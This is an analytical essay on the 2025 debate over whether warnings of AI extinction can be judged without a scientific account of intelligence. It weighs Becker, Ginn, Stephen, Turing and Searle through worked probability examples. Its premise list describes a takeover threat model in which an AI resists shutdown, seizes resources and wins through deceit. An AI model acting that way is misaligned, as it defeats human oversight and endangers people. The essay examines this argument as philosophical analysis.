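# Can the case for AI risk be judged without a scientific account of human intelligence?

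## The dispute and the argument it concerns

The extinction argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that developers will probably build AI far more capable than humans, that this AI will probably pursue goals nobody intended, and that it would then kill or permanently disempower humanity. Its proponents include some of the people who build AI. Critics reject the argument or consider it unproven.

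Much of the dispute over AI risk concerns engineering, politics and probabilities, but part of it concerns the meaning of "intelligence". Some critics object that nobody can say what intelligence is, so warnings about machines with more of it have no clear meaning. Some defenders of the warnings reply that people who cannot explain human intelligence have no grounds to dismiss the possibility that machines could rival it. Others on both sides think neither needs a theory of intelligence to judge whether the danger is real.

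### September 2025

The current dispute centers on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scott Alexander, who reviewed it on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gave its release date as 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, and Soares is its president. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced MIRI's new strategy on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, as "death with dignity".

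The first of the two objections discussed here appeared on 12 September, four days before the book, in a Washington Post guest essay called "AI extremists are peddling science fiction". Its author was Aaron Ginn, according to the newsletter of the Center for Genetics and Society (2025), an advocacy group concerned with human biotechnology. Ginn faults both the people who fear AI and the people who expect salvation from it for treating intelligence as a single thing one can measure. The New York Times published a profile of Yudkowsky the same day, and Bloomberg published an essay called "The AI Doomers Are Losing the Argument".

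On 19 September, three days after the book came out, The Atlantic published a review by Adam Becker titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Becker had already written a book against Silicon Valley's visions of the future. He made a similar complaint about intelligence and added that Yudkowsky and Soares cite no scientific literature for their view of intelligence.

David Stephen, who writes about what he calls conceptual brain science, replied to Becker in the online outlet Irish Tech News. He asked what the evidence-based scientific case for human intelligence was, and argued that critics without one had little justification for disdaining the warnings. His article cites a news report of 20 September, so it appeared on or after that date. In a separate article for the same outlet, Stephen gave Ginn much the same answer, and asked why nobody who cared about the question had founded a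 laboratory to study human intelligence.

Critics kept raising the objection after the book's first reviews. In October 2025 the writer Dave Karpf recorded a conversation with Becker about the book, and in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* Karpf lists the failure to define intelligence as the book's basic problem. *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026), in the local newspaper Random Lengths News, makes the same objection. Its writer doubts that anyone will ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, when "we cannot even agree on what intelligence is".

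Better-known people took up the dispute too. Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined and set out his objections in an open letter. His first objection was that the warnings rest on an underdeveloped conception of intelligence. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument needs nothing so philosophically dubious. On 23 November 2026, Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay whose subtitle begins with the word "intelligence".

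### The argument, premise by premise

Proponents state the extinction argument in many ways, and the shortest versions leave out most of the steps. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, reduces the book it discusses to two claims: AI companies are trying to build something smarter than humans at everything, and success would mean the end of life on Earth. Getting from "smarter" to "the end of life" takes several premises, each of which relies on the idea of intelligence.

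1. **Developers will probably build a superintelligence**, a system that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all the cognitive tasks that matter to the argument. Intelligence here is something that comes in amounts. Developers can produce more of it, and the supply does not run out at the human level.

2. **A superintelligence will probably pursue goals that its makers did not intend.** Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour out line by line, and they have no reliable way to check what a system has learned to aim at. Proponents add the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so that a system does not become kind by becoming clever. For this to hold, "intelligence" has to mean something like skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Anyone who counts wisdom or decency as part of intelligence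 will not grant it.

3. **Most such goals would give the system reason to act against humans.** People might switch it off, and they occupy land and use energy that would serve nearly any large project. Intelligence enters as foresight: the system has to work out that staying switched on and gathering resources would help it, even though nobody gave it those aims.

4. **If it acted against humans, it would win.** Here intelligence has to turn into power over the world, through planning, persuasion, invention or deceit. In Becker's paraphrase of the book, the machine could outsmart us however it chose.

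From these it follows that humanity will probably die out or lose control of its future for good.

The book's title, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", is weaker than the forecast of extinction because it is a conditional and needs only the last three premises. A critic who thinks nobody will ever build a superintelligence can reject the forecast without contradicting the title. But if superintelligence is impossible, a ban on building it would protect nobody. Doubts about whether "intelligence" names something that can grow without limit mostly affect the first premise, which the title does not need. Both claims need the fourth premise, so doubts about whether intelligence brings power affect them both.

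The premises also multiply. Write p₁ for the probability of the first premise, p₂ for the probability of the second if the first is true, and so on down the list. The probability that all four hold is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

If each of the four premises has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.66. If each has a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.06. These numbers are only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. Serious doubt about one premise lowers the product however sure everyone is of the rest, which is why an argument over a single word can matter so much. The product covers only this route to catastrophe, and a person who thinks it small may still fear AI for other reasons.

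### Definition, measure and mechanism

People who ask what intelligence is may want a definition, a measure or a mechanistic account. A definition states what the word applies to. A measure is a procedure that gives a system a score, whether or not anyone can explain the score. A mechanistic account explains how the parts of a brain or a machine produce intelligent behaviour. Having one of these does not guarantee having the others.

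Fever is a useful example because medicine acquired a definition, a measure and a mechanism for it at very different times. Ancient physicians recognized a fever by laying a hand on the patient. "An illness in which the body is abnormally hot" was a good enough definition to work with, though it left borderline cases unclear. A usable measure came much later. In 1868 Carl Wunderlich, a physician in Leipzig, published a study of thermometer readings from some 25,000 patients, and doctors took from it the figure of 37 °C as normal. Researchers did not work out the mechanism until the twentieth century. During an infection, immune cells release signalling molecules that raise the level of prostaglandin E2 in the brain. The hypothalamus, the region that regulates body temperature, then sets a higher target temperature than usual, and the patient shivers until the body reaches it.

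For most of that history, a doctor could correctly say that a patient had a fever, that it was worse than the day before and that the patient might die of the illness. The doctor could do this with no theory of fever, or with a false one about an imbalance of humours.

An account of the mechanism behind a symptom can matter a good deal for predicting the effect of a new treatment, even if nobody needed it to see that the patient was ill. A thermometer can give the same reading for fever and heatstroke, but in a fever the hypothalamus has raised its target temperature, whereas in heatstroke the target is unchanged and the body is failing to shed heat. Aspirin therefore brings down a fever but does not help with heatstroke, a difference that thermometer readings alone could not explain.

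Whether intelligence resembles fever in the relevant way is disputed. Body temperature turned out to be a single physical quantity, and a better thermometer could settle a disagreement about it. Ginn and Becker both deny that intelligence is like that. The fever example shows only that lacking a definition, a measure or a mechanism does not automatically mean lacking all three.

Once the demands for a definition, a measure and a mechanism are separated, part of the exchange of September 2025 looks like people answering different questions. Ginn complained about both definition and measurement, Becker mainly about measurement. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence in terms of predicting and steering events, and Becker quotes their definition, so his objection cannot be that they gave none. Stephen replied by asking for a mechanism as well as a definition, then sketched his own theory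 about electrical and chemical signals in clusters of neurons. Even if that theory were right, Becker would still lack a way to put a bat and a chess champion on one scale, and having a perfect scale would not explain to Stephen what neurons do. The writer in Random Lengths News moves from one demand to another within a few sentences, from our failure to agree on what intelligence is to the faults of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

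### Undercutting, rebutting and the burden of proof

The philosopher John Pollock named two ways to attack an argument. A critic can undercut it by showing that it fails to support its conclusion, or rebut it by giving reason to think the conclusion is false.

Suppose a man says it will rain tomorrow because his knee aches. His daughter's diary shows that the knee aches before 60 per cent of wet days and 60 per cent of dry days. This undercuts his argument, because the ache is not evidence about the weather. But the diary doesn't show that tomorrow will be dry. The chance of rain is still what it was without the ache, perhaps 30 per cent at that time of year. If she instead shows him a forecast of settled high pressure, she rebuts his claim by giving him a reason to expect a dry day.

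If the complaint that nobody can define intelligence succeeds, it shows only that the extinction argument gives no good reason to expect extinction. A critic who wants to claim that humanity is safe needs further evidence. Stephen's reply is limited in a similar way. If he is right that critics lack the standing to object, their objection fails, but the extinction argument is no stronger than it was before they objected. Stephen seems to partly recognise this, since he also points to what language models can already do, which is a separate argument and would need its own support.

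The consequences of a successful undercut depend on who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to give reasons for a claim before others are expected to accept it or act on it. The disputants disagree about this. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, which puts nearly all of the burden on Yudkowsky and Soares. Stephen wants critics to produce a science of human intelligence before they dismiss anyone. Accepting a claim and acting on it may also require different amounts of evidence. For example, people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds without first believing that there is a fire.

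### "Doomers", "dismissers" and three positions

Most of the names for each camp come from the other camp. Critics call proponents "doomers", often as an insult. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of the technology, and that Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a firebomb attack on the home of the company's chief executive. The word can also be used more mildly. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* has it in the title and appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many proponents write, and Stephen uses it for people he is defending. Ginn pairs doomers with "zealots", who believe that a godlike AI will save us. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same hope in the books of futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

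The opposing label is "dismisser", for someone who brushes the warnings aside without answering them. It is less common, and Stephen prefers the harsher "deniers". Both words imply that critics are complacent, but many are not. The writer in Random Lengths News, who criticizes the extinction argument, still thinks AI threatens catastrophe because it is unintelligent and people have let it make consequential decisions anyway.

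There are three positions on the narrower question of intelligence. The first is that warnings about superintelligence deserve no credence until someone can say what intelligence is and how to measure it. The second, Stephen's, is that people who have no science of human intelligence have no standing to reject warnings about artificial intelligence. The third is that neither side needs such a science, because the argument depends on what AI systems can do or might later be able to do. Someone can hold the third position and still think the extinction argument fails on other grounds.

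They disagree partly about language, over whether "intelligence" means the same thing in all four premises, and partly about fact, over whether it names one quantity that can rise far past the human level. They also disagree about whether anyone can predict the effects of a thing without a theory of it, and about who has to produce evidence, and how much, before anyone else must listen.

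## The case for rejecting the warnings because intelligence is undefined

Becker and Ginn meant different things by the objection. Becker was complaining about evidence. In the passages of his review that Stephen quotes, he attributes the book's missing citations to the lack of a scientific consensus, and he writes that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on "flat assertions and shaky analogies" instead of making the scientific case they should have made. He thinks the largest hole in the book is the idea of superintelligence itself.

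Ginn was more concerned with the standard of comparison. Anyone who predicts that AI will match humans needs a way to say how intelligent humans are. Stephen quotes Ginn as saying that nobody can define or measure human intelligence "with precision". Ginn calls IQ scores and diplomas crude proxies, and he doubts that any test can capture empathy, judgment or creativity. He concludes that if we haven't "solved" human intelligence, it is "incoherent" to judge a machine by it.

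### Why researchers find the word hard to pin down

Scholars had worked out both complaints more carefully. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, points out that textbooks define AI by whatever problems look difficult but solvable at the time of writing. Chess and the quiz show Jeopardy! were on the list until machines beat the champions at both and phones began to play chess at grandmaster level. Experts now tend to define AI by comparison with human intelligence, which Eden finds little help. Psychologists mostly measure human intelligence with IQ tests, which do not account for strategic talent, social competence or the tool use of animals. One well-known definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, covers any agent in any environment. But it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. No algorithm can compute that length in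 general, so the definition does not provide a usable measure.

Eden concludes that these difficulties "undermine our ability to assess" AI's risks, since we don't know which capabilities are coming, how soon, or how likely people are to lose control of them. He doesn't dismiss the risks himself, and he wrote his report to refute arguments that others had used to dismiss them. He thinks everyone is guessing because the word "intelligence" is unclear. He allows that no significant advances may be near, but also that AI may be able to "turn the lights off" before anyone can blink.

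More research might clear up some of that confusion. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) doubt that it can clear up all of it, because they think disagreements about intelligence are partly disagreements about values. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does, and the trio's paper, *Unsocial Intelligence*, argues that "intelligent" is thick too. The paper's examples show how much the resulting definitions can differ. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would test a machine by asking it to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak would send it into an ordinary American home to make coffee. A trading program could pass the first test and fail the second.

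Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors don't regard this as a flaw in the concept, and they don't infer that warnings about AI are false. They want people to choose the values openly, and they don't want a few companies to make that choice alone. They also caution sceptics of AGI against assuming that everyone who uses the term means the same thing by it. The comparison with health suggests that their argument is of limited use to a critic of the extinction argument. People disagree about whether deafness is a form of ill health, partly because their values differ, but smoking damages health on every serious definition. A claim that uses a thick word can still be plainly true when the rival definitions agree about the case.

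In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres drew an engineering lesson from the disagreement. Engineers test whether a system does a stated job under stated conditions. For example, an inspector can check whether a lift's cable holds its maximum load. A system that is supposed to do any task in any circumstances has no such specification, so nobody can test its safety in this way. The educational organisation Globaia illustrates their point with four definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", while Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, ask for a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". A machine with no feelings might meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

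New definitions of AGI have not satisfied these critics. Hanna and Bender (2025), on their podcast, discussed one from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, who propose giving AI systems the cognitive tests that psychologists give people and scoring them from 0 to 100 per cent. Emily Bender, a linguist, suggested that Hendrycks and his co-authors had heard the criticism that AGI is "unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal" and had tried to paper over it. She has some reason for saying so, because a system can be scored on these tests without anyone specifying what it is for.

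Some critics suspect that the vagueness benefits companies and people in power. Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), says that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* complains that neither "general" nor "intelligence" has a good definition in psychology or neuroscience, and that the words serve people in power who want to push the technology forward. This may be a good reason to distrust a sales pitch, but it has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies to stop.

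Most of this literature is about AGI, whereas the extinction argument is about superintelligence. If the claim is that machines will go far beyond the human level, it matters less exactly where that level lies. But the question of which abilities count is just as important for superintelligence as for AGI.

### From an undefined word to a rejected argument

None of these people sets out the inference step by step. A version that would get from the undefined word to rejecting the extinction argument goes like this:

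1. The extinction argument depends on the claim that machines will have far more intelligence than humans.
2. Nobody should believe a claim about how much of something there will be unless somebody can say what the thing is and how to tell when there is more of it.
3. Nobody can do this for intelligence.
4. So nobody should believe the extinction argument.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending the warnings has to deny one of them. The third premise is exaggerated. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence in terms of prediction and steering, and psychologists have measures of it, though Ginn denies that these are precise. The precision a measure needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. A kitchen scale that is off by 20 grams can still tell a letter from a brick, even if it can't tell which of two letters is heavier, and the extinction argument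 concerns very large differences. A critic can find a better reply in Eden, who describes superintelligence as the level at which IQ scores become meaningless. If so, superintelligence is beyond the range of IQ tests, as a lorry is beyond the range of a kitchen scale.

The second premise is harder to assess because it gives no reason why the claim would be unworthy of belief. The claim might be meaningless, it might be meaningful but impossible to check, or it might be checkable but its defenders have failed to produce the evidence. Critics often switch between these charges without saying so, although each would require a very different proof.

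### The charge that the claim means nothing

To support this charge, a critic would have to show that no reasonable way of making "AI will surpass human intelligence" more precise would make it true or false. "One divided by zero is a large number" is a sentence of this kind, because no further detail about the number would make it true or false.

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post by XiXiDu, comes closest to making this case. XiXiDu modelled it on an essay in which Yudkowsky attacked "emergence" as an empty explanation. The post's test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". Whether the claim is that superhuman intelligence or superhuman magic will use the internet to gain physical manipulators, XiXiDu argues, you expect exactly the same events, so the word "intelligence" added nothing to the claim.

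One commenter replied that "The cheetah will win because it is fast" isn't a deep explanation, but it implies that the cheetah didn't need a head start or lazy rivals. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" implies that he didn't just have more men or better luck. Another commenter noted that one in sixteen average generals would win four even battles in a row by chance. How strongly four wins suggest brilliance depends on how common brilliance is. If half of all generals are brilliant, and brilliant generals always win, a general with four straight wins has about a 94 per cent chance of being brilliant. If only one in a hundred is brilliant, the chance is about 14 per cent. This calculation would be impossible if "brilliant general" meant nothing, because the victories couldn't be evidence of brilliance.

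XiXiDu still has a fair complaint against some proponents of the warnings. When asked how a machine would get control of a factory or an army, they reply "by being intelligent," which doesn't explain how.

A forecast with an undefined word in it can have a meaning that is merely spread out. Suppose a speaker predicts "superintelligence by 2040" and declines to explain herself. Her listeners can think of three things she might mean, and they attach a probability to each:

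- An AI system outdoes the best individual human at nearly every intellectual task: 60 per cent.
- An AI system outdoes the best human organisations, such as leading laboratories and military staffs, at nearly every such task: 30 per cent.
- An AI system outdoes all of humanity working together: 10 per cent.

The probabilities are invented, but the strictest meaning has a precedent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Nick Bostrom thinks the comparison should include the combined intellectual capability of humanity.

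A listener who doesn't know which meaning she intended can give them weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. The probability that what she said will come true is then

60w₁ + 30w₂ + 10w₃ per cent.

With equal weights, the average probability across the three meanings is about 33 per cent, and no choice of weights takes it below 10 or above 60. To get an average of zero, a critic would have to show that the probability is zero under all three meanings, which requires facts about machines rather than facts about the word "intelligence".

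Each meaning on the list includes the ones above it, so the listeners can also work out the possible outcomes in 2040. There is a 10 per cent chance that some machine meets even the strictest meaning and everyone agrees that the speaker was right, and a 40 per cent chance that no machine meets even the loosest and everyone agrees that she was wrong. In the remaining 50 per cent of cases, some machine meets the loosest meaning but none meets the strictest, and people argue over whether to call such machines superintelligent. That is a serious defect in a forecast. But people could still observe what the machines were able to do, and the machines might be dangerous whatever they were called.

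A critic could object that "nearly every intellectual task" is vague too. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* covers this difficulty, since people can dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. The phrase can be made more precise in turn by listing the tasks and specifying the humans, and the probabilities will shift as it is. To sustain the charge of meaninglessness, the critic would have to show that this process never produces a claim that can be checked. That looks hopeless for tasks such as chess, where anyone can check whether the machine won.

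### Whether "AI will never match us" survives

A critic who finds "intelligence" too unclear for "AI will surpass us" to mean anything can't use the same word to say that AI will never match us, because the denial of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless. The writer in Random Lengths News, who doubts for this reason that anyone will achieve AGI, comes close to making this mistake. Ginn is also inconsistent. In the passage that Stephen quotes, he calls the intelligence of AI "hollow" and then says that "in harnessing it we multiply our own", which treats intelligence as a quantity just after he has denied that it is one.

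Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities. Right or wrong, this is a factual claim, and it presupposes that "general intelligence" has a clear enough meaning for us to discover that there isn't any.

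A critic can fairly reply to the symmetry by asserting neither sentence. She can consistently say, "I don't know what you mean by superintelligence, so I neither expect it nor rule it out." But then she can't reassure anybody or call the warnings science fiction, as the title of Ginn's essay does, because either would be a judgment about what will happen. Once somebody gives her the three meanings from the example, she no longer has that reason to withhold judgment and has to say how likely she thinks each of them is.

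Some critics do argue from what machines can and cannot do. In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls AGI an "illusion" that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. An account of the article in Neuroscience News, credited to Tess Malone, includes the claim that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own. If that is true and stays true, it counts directly against the premise that a hostile AI would win, however intelligence is defined. The same account includes a recommendation for separate rules in separate fields, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling copyright. This makes sense if AGI is an illusion, but it would leave a gap if someone built a system whose dangers belonged to no particular profession.

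### The charge that nobody can test it

A claim can be meaningful but untestable. A critic who calls a prediction untestable has to show that nothing anyone could observe before the predicted event should change its probability. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, makes this accusation in its title. It criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables.

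Vague wording does make claims harder to test, as Eden's moving list of difficult problems shows. Proponents can avoid admitting a mistake by saying that a harmless new system wasn't a superintelligence yet, and critics can do the same by saying that a remarkable one wasn't real intelligence.

Both sides could agree on the tasks beforehand. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) urge AI researchers to do roughly this by adopting shared, measurable definitions, partly to assess risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the best standard for assessing risks may differ from the best one for tracking progress, and that choosing a standard for risk means deciding which risks matter most. They are right, but people who make the extinction argument have already made that choice. Someone who worries about a takeover will care much more about how well a system deceives people and acquires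 resources than about its exam marks.

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test an AGI for safety. That is a claim about the machine, and it doesn't imply that nobody can test the prediction that the machine would be dangerous. If they are right, nobody could certify an AGI as safe, which is a reason not to build one. Gebru and Torres do question whether anyone should build one, though for different reasons than Yudkowsky and Soares. On this point, their argument doesn't support a critic who wants development to continue.

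### The charge that nobody has supported it

Becker's complaint requires no theory of meaning, and it is the most damaging of the three if he can support it. To do that, he would have to show that the evidence for at least one of the premises is missing or too weak. He would also have to look beyond the book, since a badly argued book can have a true thesis.

His point about the missing citations partly supports rejecting the warnings, and Mechanize adds that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a fictional story. The number of allegories matters little, because an analogy can be good evidence when two cases are alike in the relevant respect. There can also be evidence without consensus, since psychologists who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree about what a particular program did. But if a reader looks for a reason to think that machine intelligence can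 keep rising past the human level and finds only assertion, the book should not change how likely she thinks this is.

Becker could make this complaint even with a perfect definition of intelligence, so its strength doesn't depend on the word being undefined. He also offers counterexamples to the claim, such as people who are brilliant in one field and hopeless in another, and a claim must mean something to have counterexamples. A critic who follows him can therefore call the claim meaningless only as a fallback argument.

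### Why vagueness doesn't help proponents

Proponents of the warnings sometimes argue from the same unclarity. They say that because we don't understand intelligence, we can't rule out a machine with far more of it. That is true, but it is no reason to expect one. In the 2040 example, not knowing what the speaker meant could never raise the probability above 60 per cent.

Eden reports that writers on the "singularity", a supposed turning point at which superintelligence appears, liken it to the event horizon of a black hole because we can't foresee what happens on the other side. This comparison is also awkward for proponents, because anyone who takes it literally can't predict what follows the singularity, including extinction.

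A proponent can also easily take the likelihood of "superintelligence" from one meaning of the word and the danger from another. Suppose that a system able to outdo all of humanity together is 10 per cent likely, and would bring a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe from such a system is then 5 per cent. A proponent who has persuaded his audience that "superintelligence" in the loosest sense is 60 per cent likely might multiply that by the 50 per cent and announce a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, even though the 50 per cent applies only to the stronger system. Weaker systems might bring dangers of their own, but he would have to argue for those separately.

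## The case that critics must first explain human intelligence

Stephen turned Becker's demand for scientific evidence around and made it of the critics who scoff at predictions about machines.

### Stephen's argument

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows how the brain produces intelligence, and there is no generally accepted definition of human intelligence.
2. Someone with neither a mechanism nor a definition can't say what a machine would have to lack in order to fall short of us.
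3. Someone who can't say this has no ground for scorning the prediction that machines will rival or surpass us.
4. So critics have no ground for scorning it.

Stephen states only the first step and the conclusion, which he hedges by calling the disdain "probably meritless". The two steps between them are roughly what he needs to reach that conclusion.

He doesn't hold proponents to the same standard. He grants that "doomers" may be extreme and may have no case based on neuroscience, but he thinks it is misleading to dismiss them when AI can already contribute, to varying degrees, to all human work. That reason doesn't depend on whether neuroscientists can explain human intelligence.

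Stephen tries to meet his own demand for an explanation of human intelligence. He distinguishes memory from intelligence, which he defines in his reply to Ginn as the use of memory for an "expected, desired or advantageous outcome". For example, the brain's record of a chair is a memory, and using that record is intelligence. By this definition, language models already have some intelligence, since they hold a lot of information and can use it. He adds that intelligence doesn't require understanding, because a person can carry out a task without knowing what it is for. As for the mechanism, he proposes that sets of electrical and chemical signals travel through clusters of neurons, that a memory may exist where a set ends, and that intelligence results when signals cross between sets.

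Stephen presents this conjecture as theory and reports no experiment that would distinguish it from a rival. It also can't give him the standing he denies to critics, because if an untested sketch were enough, Becker could gain the same standing by writing one.

### Von Neumann's challenge and Turing's replies

An older challenge requires critics only to specify something a machine will never do, not to explain human intelligence. Writers usually attribute it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first computers. He is supposed to have told a sceptical listener that if she would say precisely what a machine cannot do, he could always make a machine that did just that.

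The story comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recalls in *Probability Theory*, published posthumously in 2003, that he heard von Neumann say this at a talk in Princeton in 1948. Online versions differ by a word or two, and the original depends on Jaynes's memory alone. But the thought was certainly von Neumann's, since he said in a lecture in Pasadena that September that a network of idealised neurons could do anything that someone could describe completely and unambiguously in words.

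The claim depends on what "precisely" means. If it means giving a complete procedure, the claim is close to a tautology, since computers execute procedures. If it means giving an exact criterion of success, the claim is false. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, even though the criterion for success is exact. Most of the tasks that matter to the extinction argument have a fairly clear criterion but no known procedure. For example, we could tell whether a machine had designed a working vaccine even if nobody could write down how to design one. Von Neumann saw this difficulty. In the Pasadena lecture, he suspected that the simplest full description of our ability to recognise visual likenesses might be the wiring of the visual brain itself.

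The demand that critics explain human intelligence is still useful as a challenge to them. If a critic says that machines will never "really" create anything but won't name any performance that would count as creating, she has protected her claim from refutation but given no reason to believe it.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered several such claims, among them that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. "No support is usually offered for these statements," he wrote. He suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, clumsy and each good for only one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the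 machines' limitations to a lack of storage, since until shortly before he wrote, few machines could store even a thousand digits.

Turing answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by saying that a machine in perfect working order could still draw false conclusions if it reasoned from limited evidence, as people do. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that the line wouldn't scan. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine's performance "an easy contrivance" if it could keep this up. A critic who insisted on feeling the machine's thoughts herself before accepting that it thinks would have no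 better evidence that other people think. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

These replies undercut the claim that machines will never do a particular thing, but they don't show that machines will do it. Turing conjectured that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game, now called the Turing test, well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He admitted later in the paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

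His warning about generalising from a small sample applies to proponents too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who think the danger is grave, say in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism* that many things AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That is a good reason to distrust people who call something impossible without giving an argument. But such examples leave out the things people rightly called impossible, such as perpetual motion machines, so they can't show how often these judgments are wrong.

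### What a critic has to explain

Suppose a woman has headaches that no doctor can explain, and a man offers to sell her a copper bracelet to treat them. She points out that he tested it only on people whose headaches were already fading. He answers that she can't dismiss the bracelet because she doesn't know what causes headaches. But she can still reasonably decide not to buy it, because his test gave her no reason to think it works, and she doesn't need a theory of headaches to see that.

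A critic who only undercuts the extinction argument is in her position. Becker doesn't have to know what neurons do to point out that a chapter contains an allegory where it needs evidence. Stephen's third step is false for such critics, who find a prediction unsupported without claiming to know that it is wrong.

A critic who says that machines can't reach human ability is making a claim about every machine that anyone will ever build, and she has to support it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at Toronto, holds that the claim that human-level language is beyond any computer needs a proof, whereas the claim that it may be is a conjecture. Even the stronger claim needn't rest on an account of the human mind. If a task required more energy than the sun gives off, no machine on Earth could perform it, however human thinking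 works.

People easily slide from the modest claim to the bold one. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives the example of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who cited a study of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He then told everybody to relax, because it would take spectacular luck to get AI with the intentionality of a lizard in the next thirty years. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, replied that it gave no reason for confidence in either direction. MIRI compares Brooks to someone in 1850 who knew how often attempts at heavier-than-air flight had failed. That person could reasonably doubt that anyone would succeed within sixty years, but could not be confident that success was centuries away. MIRI also says that uncertainty is no argument that AGI is imminent.

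For the same reason, "you can't explain it either" doesn't support the prediction. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that machines will surpass humans this century. She then learns that nobody can explain human intelligence. To update her odds, she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the prediction is true than if it is false. Scientists would probably be about equally baffled by the brain today either way, so the ratio is about 1 and her odds stay at about 1 to 4. But if she thinks engineers need to understand intelligence before they can build it, the ratio is below 1 and her odds fall.

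Stephen's point does count against some confident critics. A critic might put the risk at one in ten thousand because machines lack some essential ingredient of thought. If she can't say what the ingredient is or how she knows that machines will always lack it, she can't justify a number that low. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call it a "critical error" to conclude that we needn't worry because we don't fully understand intelligence, and they are right about this critic. They also distinguish people who deny that there is any risk from those who accept some risk but doubt its extent. Stephen conflates the two groups when he calls his opponents "deniers".

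Some critics do offer a theory of what machines lack or what limits them, and each theory has to be judged on its merits.

### Consciousness and motive

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the issue of The New York Review of Books dated 9 October 2014. Searle was already famous for the thought experiment of a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers make sense to the people outside, but the man understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and he applied the same idea to Bostrom's warning:

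1. A computer manipulates symbols, and this doesn't make it conscious.
2. Nothing can have real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Only a machine with real motives could set out on its own to destroy us.
4. So no computer will set out on its own to destroy us.

In the passages that MIRI quotes, Searle says that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, their designers make them behave as if they had minds, but they have no mental life. He accepts that a person could program robots to kill. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises Searle's view that computers, like fire and nuclear reactors, are dangerous only when people misuse them.

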